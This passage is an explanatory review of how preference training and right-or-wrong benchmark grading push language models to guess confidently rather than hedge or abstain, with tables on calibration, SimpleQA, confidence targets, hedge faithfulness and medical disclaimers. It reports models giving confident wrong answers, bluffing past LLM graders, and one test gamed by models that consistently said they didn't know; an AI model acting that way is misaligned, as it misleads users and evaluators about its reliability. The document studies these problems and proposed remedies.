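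These tests use one fixed hedge and questions with a definite answer, and all five reward models are public. The companies behind the leading assistants may use reward models that score hedged answers differently.

### Whether the assistant picks up the bias

Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, whereas Leng and colleagues trained assistants on reward models' scores. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B already trained on example answers and gave it preference training with prompts that sometimes asked for a confidence score. In one run they used an ordinary reward model. In another they first corrected the reward model by training it to score high confidence above low on good answers and the reverse on bad ones. The table shows how well the assistant's stated confidence matched its accuracy (ECE, lower is better) and separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5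 is chance).

| Question set | Measure | Before preference training | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | ECE | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Science | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Common sense | ECE | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Common sense | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Misconceptions | ECE | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Misconceptions | AUROC | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

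The two runs used the same prompts and training method but different reward models, one ordinary and one corrected. The resulting assistants were about equally accurate, but with the ordinary reward model, stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This difference therefore comes from the reward model.

The evidence that preference training worsens calibration is weaker when the training doesn't include requests for confidence scores. Leng and colleagues write that this standard version also worsened calibration, but their figures show that Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell on four of the six question sets when the model answered directly. Mistral 7B's calibration mostly got slightly worse. The bias clearly worsens the calibration of stated confidence when the reward model scores it, but its effect is less predictable otherwise.

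Preference training can also lower the confidence a model expresses, as it did with Olmo 3. If developers choose training pairs in which the preferred answers admit ignorance more often than the rejected ones, the same mechanism that otherwise removes hedges will make the model admit ignorance more often.

### Whether the information is lost

One reply to these findings is that poor calibration doesn't mean a model has lost track of what it knows. Its probabilities may merely be too extreme, in which case a developer can rescale them. The usual method, temperature scaling, raises every option's probability to the power $1/T$ and divides by the total:

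$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% become about 64%, 15%, 12% and 10%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answer with less confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calls this an effective remedy for the overconfidence of tuned models, but notes that choosing $T$ requires questions with known answers.

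After tuning, token probabilities evidently still carry much of the information about whether an answer is right. Accuracy rose with tuning in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, so the models had not forgotten the answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that rescaled probabilities from GPT-4o, a fully trained assistant, still separated right answers from wrong ones well.

Asking a tuned model how confident it is does not dependably produce a calibrated estimate. Earlier studies cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the stated confidence of tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. In the 2026 comparison of six models, it was far worse. Tuned models asked for a percentage in the chat format had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for the base models and 0.22 for the tuned models' own token probabilities. The models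 had to rate wrong options as well as the answer they would have chosen, which is harder than rating a single reply.

Rescaling can't fix stated confidence scores that hardly vary with correctness, such as those from the assistant that Leng and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward model. A developer could still look in the token probabilities or activations for signs of whether an answer is correct, but the user sees only the wording, which preference training has shaped.

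## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Reward models penalise hedges because they pick up a bias from the people who rate answers. A grader without that bias can still push a model towards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never a model's best choice under this kind of grading. They also argue that most influential tests work this way, and that models will keep guessing until the tests change.

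### Why declining never pays

Suppose a model is 30% sure of its best answer. If it answers, its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points. If it declines, it scores 0. Over 100 such questions, answering scores about 30 points but gives the user about 70 wrong answers, while declining scores 0 and gives no wrong answers. Guessing scores higher even when the model is much less confident. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is still higher than that of "I don't know".

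The general proof is short. Let $g(r)$ be the score for reply $r$, which is either 0 or 1, and always 0 for an abstention. The model doesn't know which replies are right, but it knows that at least one reply would score 1. With a finite number of possible replies,

$$\sum_{r}\Pr[g(r)=1]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{some } r \text{ has } g(r)=1]=1$$

The probabilities on the left add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. The reply with that probability has a positive expected score, while every abstention has an expected score of zero.

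The proof applies to any model, including one that can search the web. Searching leaves fewer questions in doubt, but when a search finds no answer, guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know". The proof doesn't apply to tests that count "unknown" as a correct answer. One example is a bias test that describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

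Right-or-wrong grading is a better explanation for why a model answers instead of abstaining than for why its answer sounds certain. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "I think it's 28.0" the same score as "28.0", so the model has no incentive to add or drop the hedge. The pressure to drop hedges comes mostly from preference training. However, vague answers do lose points. "Sometime in autumn" is true of Adam Kalai's birthday but would score 0 on a test that requires a date, while "30 September" has some chance of scoring 1.

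OpenAI's own results show how this affects a ranking. In a summary of the research on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
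| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Ten influential tests

To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own single test. The four leaderboards use ten tests in total.

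| Test | What the model does | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Follows precise writing instructions | A program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real user requests | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |
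| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixes for real software problems | The fix passes the tests or fails | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |

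Nine of the ten benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale that may also encourage guessing. "I don't know" would probably count as a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or invented details gets 5 or 6.

Several of these tests use a language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a model can earn points by bluffing even when its answer is wrong.

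Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose which leaderboards to include. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". The lack of credit for that answer also matters more on some tests than on others. A model asked to write 300 words without commas has little reason to decline. But a model that can't fix a software fault could save a programmer time by admitting it, and SWE-bench scores that admission the same as a faulty fix.

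### Explicit confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

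$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

| Target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −1 |

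The model that is 30% sure should now decline at all three targets above zero, while one that is 80% sure should decline only at 0.9. At the 0.75 target, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3, as given in the 2026 version in *Nature*. The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

Exams such as India's JEE, NEET and GATE deduct, or have deducted, points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Researchers had also used such penalties to test language models, but mostly without stating them in the test instructions. Kalai and colleagues call a test with stated scoring an "open rubric". They want developers to apply open rubrics to established tests such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

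Stating the penalty for a wrong answer also avoids a dispute over how large it should be. No single penalty suits every question, because an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model that often declines to answer scores better than one that rarely does. Stating it lets one model do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it declines. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers across penalty levels, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

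The scheme still has only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined), so it doesn't reward appropriate hedging. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to decline when a test's instructions include a penalty for wrong answers, but still guess in ordinary conversation.

### The same incentive in reinforcement learning

A test score only measures a finished model, but reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model. When the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, as with Olmo 3's mathematics checker, the calculation for the model that is 30% sure also applies to training.

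Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. It declines in four and answers in the other four, once correctly. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and training favours the attempts that score above it:

| Attempts | Reward | Difference from the average | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right answer | 1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| 3 wrong answers | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 4 abstentions | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

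The four answers total +0.5 and the four abstentions −0.5, so training shifts the model towards answering even though three of its four answers were wrong. More generally, if a share $a$ of the attempts are abstentions and each answer is right with probability $q$, the reward for an answer is on average $aq$ above the mean, and the reward for an abstention is $(1-a)q$ below it.

The push against declining disappears when none of the attempts is right, because every attempt then scores 0. If the model guesses a birthday in all eight attempts, at least one will be right only about 2% of the time. This reward therefore discourages declining mainly on problems the model can sometimes solve. It would lead the model to guess unknown birthdays only if the habit of answering spread from those problems to ones the model has almost no chance of solving.

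Some experimental evidence supports this direct effect. Kang and colleagues' trivia model learned to guess or to decline depending on how they scored declining. However, the version that guessed lost points both for wrong answers and for declining, whereas both scored 0 in Olmo 3's mathematics training. AbstentionBench's results for reasoning training are weaker evidence, because the choice of training problems may explain them.

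Olmo 3 7B Instruct declined slightly more biography requests after reinforcement learning than before it, so right-or-wrong rewards for some tasks don't necessarily make a model guess more on others.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models. It argues that if they score confidence and detail above accuracy, training favours detailed fabrications. The paper does not measure this effect, but the experiments on reward models' bias against hedges make it plausible.

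### Leaderboards and developers' choices

Leaderboards can affect a model only indirectly, through the people who build it. Developers rely partly on test scores to choose data, training methods and the version to release. If a change makes a model more honest but lowers its accuracy, a developer who looks only at accuracy will reject it. OpenAI's summary likewise states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

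Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of such a choice on four leading reasoning models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They applied a simple method for reducing wrong answers, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it declines to answer. The table shows accuracy and the net score (right minus wrong answers), both as shares of all questions, for prompts that don't mention scoring.

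| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with the method | Net score, normal | Net score, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The method lowers accuracy and raises the net score for all four models, so a developer would keep it if they chose by net score but not if they chose by accuracy.

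When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved results at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, where declining has no benefit, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of declining. The accuracy gain there shows that a second attempt can help, but it isn't evidence that grading on accuracy alone stops discouraging abstention.

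The experiment shows which model a developer would choose based on accuracy, but there is little direct evidence of which models developers do choose. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports several of the surveyed tests or close variants of them, while a Stanford review found that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". This tells us which scores developers publish but doesn't show which models they discard. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, are well placed to know how developers use scores, but they don't describe a company rejecting a more honest model because its accuracy was lower.

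Leaderboards probably discourage developers from releasing models that are honest about what they don't know, but evidently don't always stop them. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Haiku, which declined to answer far more often than its competitors.

### How large the incentive is

The proof shows that guessing raises the expected score, but it doesn't show by how much. If guesses are almost never right, a developer loses very little accuracy by letting a model decline. Kalai and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of this gain for SimpleQA. In a separate run, they gave GPT-5-mini the questions unchanged, and then again with a statement that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess.

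| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction, the model gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so only about 9% of the added answers were right. The gain was still enough to change the model's ranking relative to o4-mini, which scored 20.6% without the instruction and 20.2% with it.

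The four larger models differed more. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. The other three declined at most about 7% and gained one point or less. On difficult factual questions, a cautious model can lose between five and ten points of accuracy by declining, which is a lot on a leaderboard where a point or two separates the top models. The loss may be different in programming or mathematics, which the experiment didn't cover.

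### Models that guess despite a penalty

Telling a model about the penalty for errors helps but does not fully solve the problem, which suggests that scoring is not the only cause. When the prompt stated that declining would earn half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors, the net score rose for all four models without any other change. Grok 4 improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models also declined more often as the stated target rose.

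The four models responded to the scoring, but they were overconfident and didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always declined would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

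This doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because developers had trained and selected these models before the experiment. Stating a penalty in the prompt can change a model's goal, but it can't give the model an accurate estimate of whether an answer is right. Training with such penalties might improve that estimate, but a prompt alone evidently isn't enough.

### Whether users want an answer anyway

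Another objection is that models guess because people like getting answers. If so, a company would have a commercial reason to discourage models from abstaining even if every leaderboard penalised errors. WildBench's scale is at least consistent with that preference, since it ranks a flawed but useful reply above an unhelpful one.

Kalai and colleagues respond that a good score should reflect how useful an answer is, which depends on the situation. With an explicit target, the same model can guess in one situation and decline in another. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

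The experiment with the four models doesn't measure what users prefer. Preference data from earlier studies show a slight bias against hedged answers, but someone who prefers a plain answer to a hedged one may still prefer an abstention to a confident error. Raters also often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so their approval doesn't show that they would accept the error if they knew about it. If people do prefer answers to abstentions, changing leaderboards would remove only part of the pressure to guess, because preference training would still reward guessing.

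### How scoring has changed

Some leaderboards now give credit for declining. In the Intelligence Index v5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, the 5% weight for not hallucinating on AA-Omniscience is enough to reverse the incentive on that test, even though accuracy counts for 10%. For the earlier example of a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and either guesses or declines the rest, the points are:

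| Behaviour | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points towards the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64% | 100% | 6.4 + 0 = 6.4 |
| Declines when it doesn't know | 60% | 0% | 6.0 + 5.0 = 11.0 |

When the model declines to answer, it loses 0.4 points for accuracy and gains 5 for not hallucinating. A 20-point difference in hallucination rate is worth one point on the index, which was the gap at launch between the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But 85% of the index comes from other tests, several of which still grade by pass or fail. In FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, a coding attempt that fails any essential check scores 0.

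A second index from the same firm scores confidence itself. The Decision Index v2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 8 November, mainly ranks "decision models", specialised models that choose an answer and give it a probability. Other software typically acts on the answer if the probability is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. The score for each question is

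$$50\,\bigl(1+c-(p-c)^2\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives its answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Consider again a model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 9.5 | 36.5 |

When a score accounts for calibration as well as accuracy, a model does best by reporting its true confidence. Such a score can rank models differently than accuracy alone. On a test with 1,500 documents, a model called Clef got 36% right and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24%, but their scores were equal because Celeris was better calibrated.

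The Decision Index also illustrates a risk of rewarding abstention. One of its tests measures whether a model answers consistently when the same question appears in different forms, and models from the company Baseten scored highest largely by consistently saying they didn't know. A test that rewards declining to answer needs to check that the model couldn't have answered. The index also scores probabilities that software reads, so a good result doesn't show that a chat assistant's wording would warn a person.

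In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that researchers should publish a calibration score beside every main test score, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. They reason that training improves what developers measure, and developers seldom measure calibration. Most tests already mark answers right or wrong, so they would need only a confidence figure for each answer. Calibration is harder to measure for essays and other open-ended text, where neither correctness nor confidence has an agreed definition.

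Their proposal is compatible with penalties for errors but wouldn't replace them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration score. A user who ignores the percentage would get only errors. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%. Accuracy remained its main measure, so a developer could rise in the ranking without improving calibration.

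## Why the wording of answers says little about their reliability

A model's internal estimate of its uncertainty helps users only if the wording of its answers reflects it. In tests from 2024 to 2026, assistants used much the same tone for answers they would repeat every time and answers they would change on the next attempt. Asking them to hedge or to state their confidence as a percentage helps a little, but neither hedges nor percentages reliably identify wrong answers.

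### Matching wording to consistency

If a model would give the same answer almost every time, it can reasonably state it flatly. If its answer changes from one attempt to the next, its wording should show doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a measure of how faithful the wording is. For a response with $n$ claims $A_1,\dots,A_n$, it is

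$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}$, is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on its wording. A language model estimated decisiveness, and the estimates broadly agreed with a survey of how people understand phrases such as "highly likely". Confidence, $\mathrm{conf}$, is the share of 20 repeated answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim.

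Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times and gives four different dates. It states each date flatly, as in "She was born on 3 July", so readers take each answer as certain.

| Date | Times given | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 March | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

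The average over the ten answers is (4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.30. If the model had written "I'm not sure, but it may be 3 July", and readers took that to mean a 40% chance, the answer would score 1.

This calculation doesn't use the true date. A model that replied "3 July" all ten times would also score 1 for an unhedged answer, even if the birthday were in autumn. Faithful wording would therefore reveal when a model is guessing, but not when it consistently repeats a misconception.

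Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that this limited aim is still worth pursuing, because a model that can only answer or decline has to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. A hedged answer still gives the user the information, along with a warning. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%.

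Yona and colleagues score each model by averaging its faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence. In 2024, five models from the GPT and Gemini families scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and expressed no uncertainty. When the models were told to hedge if unsure, the best score rose to 0.70, reached by Gemini Ultra on one of two question sets, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged on answers they gave consistently, and often gave inconsistent answers without hedging.

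Later results need to be read with care because a model can score higher on this measure by hedging more, without placing its hedges any better. A model that worded every answer as if it had an even chance of being right, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, because 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is higher than any model scored in 2024, although the wording would give users no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

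### Telling models to hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten question sets. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded almost fully certain even when their answers varied widely. Two base models scored 0.45 and 0.47, so preference training can't be the only cause of flat wording. Using the best of several simple instructions for each question set raised the averages to 0.50–0.62. No single instruction worked best for every model.

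The researchers then tested longer system prompts that described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. They also tested prompts with the examples but without the description. The table gives scores on one set of factual questions. Paired figures come from prompts written by two different models.

| Model | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges | Examples and description |
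|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

More than half of each gain came from the examples alone. None of the scores is above the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging everything equally, so they don't show that the models learned to hedge in the right places. People still preferred the new answers to those produced by the simple instruction 83% of the time.

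### What a hedge means in newer models

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of tasks. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. They then measured each model's confidence, again by repeated sampling, and averaged it over the sentences containing each hedge.

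The average confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedges differed from its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge by 0.11 when the questions came from the same task and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's "likely" meant in one subject would be far off in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. But its hedges all expressed nearly the same confidence, with a standard deviation of only 8% of their average (16% for GPT-5), so their meanings were bound to carry over well between tasks.

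The models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges at all, once told to do so, therefore gives some indication of its confidence, and much more than its choice between "probably" and "possibly" does.

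A reasoning model's wording can stay fairly decisive even when most of its answers are wrong, although it has room to weigh its doubts before answering. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisively seven open models, most of them reasoning models, worded each step of their reasoning. QwQ-32B solved 87% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 11% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 6% of the exam questions right with a decisiveness of 0.68.

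Training on reasoning examples can also make a model sound less sure without a matching drop in its confidence. Such training made Qwen2.5 7B question and correct itself more, and its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58. But confidence read from its hidden states and token probabilities stayed at about 0.92, and a simpler measure based on token probabilities alone fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. System prompts like those from *MetaFaith* left average faithfulness almost unchanged in the reasoning models.

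How closely these models' wording matches their confidence depends on how confidence is measured. Gani and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.63 between decisiveness and confidence when they used the simpler token-probability measure, but only 0.10 when they measured confidence by resampling steps. Scores from this study and from *MetaFaith* are therefore not directly comparable.

### The same question on different days

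Anyone can run a rough version of the sampling test by asking a chatbot the same question again. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade-press article in Disrupts, reports that Full Fact tested five models.

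The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the repeated answers by hand against five criteria:

- factual accuracy
- transparency, including whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations
- timeliness
- consistency over time and across different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, such as balance on democratically important questions

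The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

The benchmark has only 22 questions, chosen by fact-checkers, so it can't give a general error rate. An answer could change between Sunday and Monday because of the model's uncertainty, a product update, or different search results. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only one answer can't tell from it that the chatbot gave a different one the day before.

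Asking the same question repeatedly also can't reveal every missing qualification. A chatbot may give a reader in Wales the rule for England every time, and it would then look both confident and consistent. The answer should say that the rule applies in England, which matters more here than adding "probably".

### Asking for a percentage

Stating confidence as a number avoids the ambiguity of words, and a model can learn to produce useful confidence estimates. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives an early example.

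"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes training a model to attach a confidence to its answers to arithmetic questions. One training example correctly rounds 57,368 to the nearest hundred but gives a confidence of only 19%, because the figure reflects how often the model got similar questions right. In a version that used words instead of numbers, arbitrary labels such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". The labels evidently got their meaning from the training rather than from ordinary English.

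Without such training, the confidence figures that models state are less useful. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that GPT-4 and four other models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest that the models may be copying the way people talk about confidence. At each confidence level, the share of correct answers was much lower than the stated figure, and the figures were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, the stated figures had an AUROC of 0.522, close to chance, against 0.605 for methods that used the model's internal probabilities.

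Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got a more favourable result by changing the prompt. When they asked GPT-3.5 for one answer and a probability on science exam questions, the calibration error was 0.234. When they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, it fell to 0.065. However, a measure of how well the probabilities ranked the answers rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. Asking for several guesses made the probabilities more realistic overall but did little to show which answers were wrong.

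Small open models still state very high confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), between 87% and 97% of the stated confidences were at the top of the scale, and AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. With a different prompt that offered ten verbal categories, most models' accuracy fell from 59–76% to below 5%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Rewording the request as a question about percentages didn't remove the overconfidence in any model.

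A model's stated confidence still depends on how the request is worded. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), it was very stable when researchers reworded the request for an answer (a robustness score of 0.99) and less so when they reworded the request for confidence (0.91). Stated confidence can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), models rated the same answers repeatedly. Claude's ratings had a typical standard deviation of 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but 13 points on the harder science questions of GPQA. Stated confidence from a large model can still be moderately informative, as Gemini's ratings reached an AUROC of 0.75 on medical exam questions.

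A model's stated confidence can be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could identify which answer a 17-year-old had written. The models that made the worst errors reported confidence of 73% to 88%. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. Anyone who sent only the low-confidence answers from Gemini, GPT-4o or Grok for human review would have checked the wrong ones. This was one narrow task, in which the models mistook a style of writing for evidence of the writer's age, but users can't easily tell whether stated confidence is reliable for the kind of question they are asking.

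### Why a general disclaimer carries no information about an answer

Whether a model adds a disclaimer such as "I am an AI and not a doctor" usually depends on the topic, not the answer. Like a hedge that appears equally often in right and wrong answers, the disclaimer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. New users may learn from it that the assistant makes mistakes, but repeating it adds little.

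Medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared from model outputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models on 500 medical questions based on real internet searches and 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. Each model received every question and image three times between February and April 2025. The study counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model isn't a medical professional or isn't qualified to give medical advice. The table gives the results for the written questions, by the year the study assigns to each model.

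| Year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline is real but less steady than it looks from these averages. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, so the other eight models averaged about 1%. The decline is clearest among OpenAI's models, where the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

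For images, the study reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to its answers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at around 10%.

Even when disclaimers were common, they were a poor guide to errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. The image models added more disclaimers to high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. This reflects how serious a case is, but a model may read an alarming image correctly and misread a harmless-looking one. Sharma and colleagues also found that models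 with higher diagnostic accuracy used fewer disclaimers. They didn't compare right and wrong answers from the same model, so there is no evidence that users lost a signal about individual answers when disclaimers became rarer.

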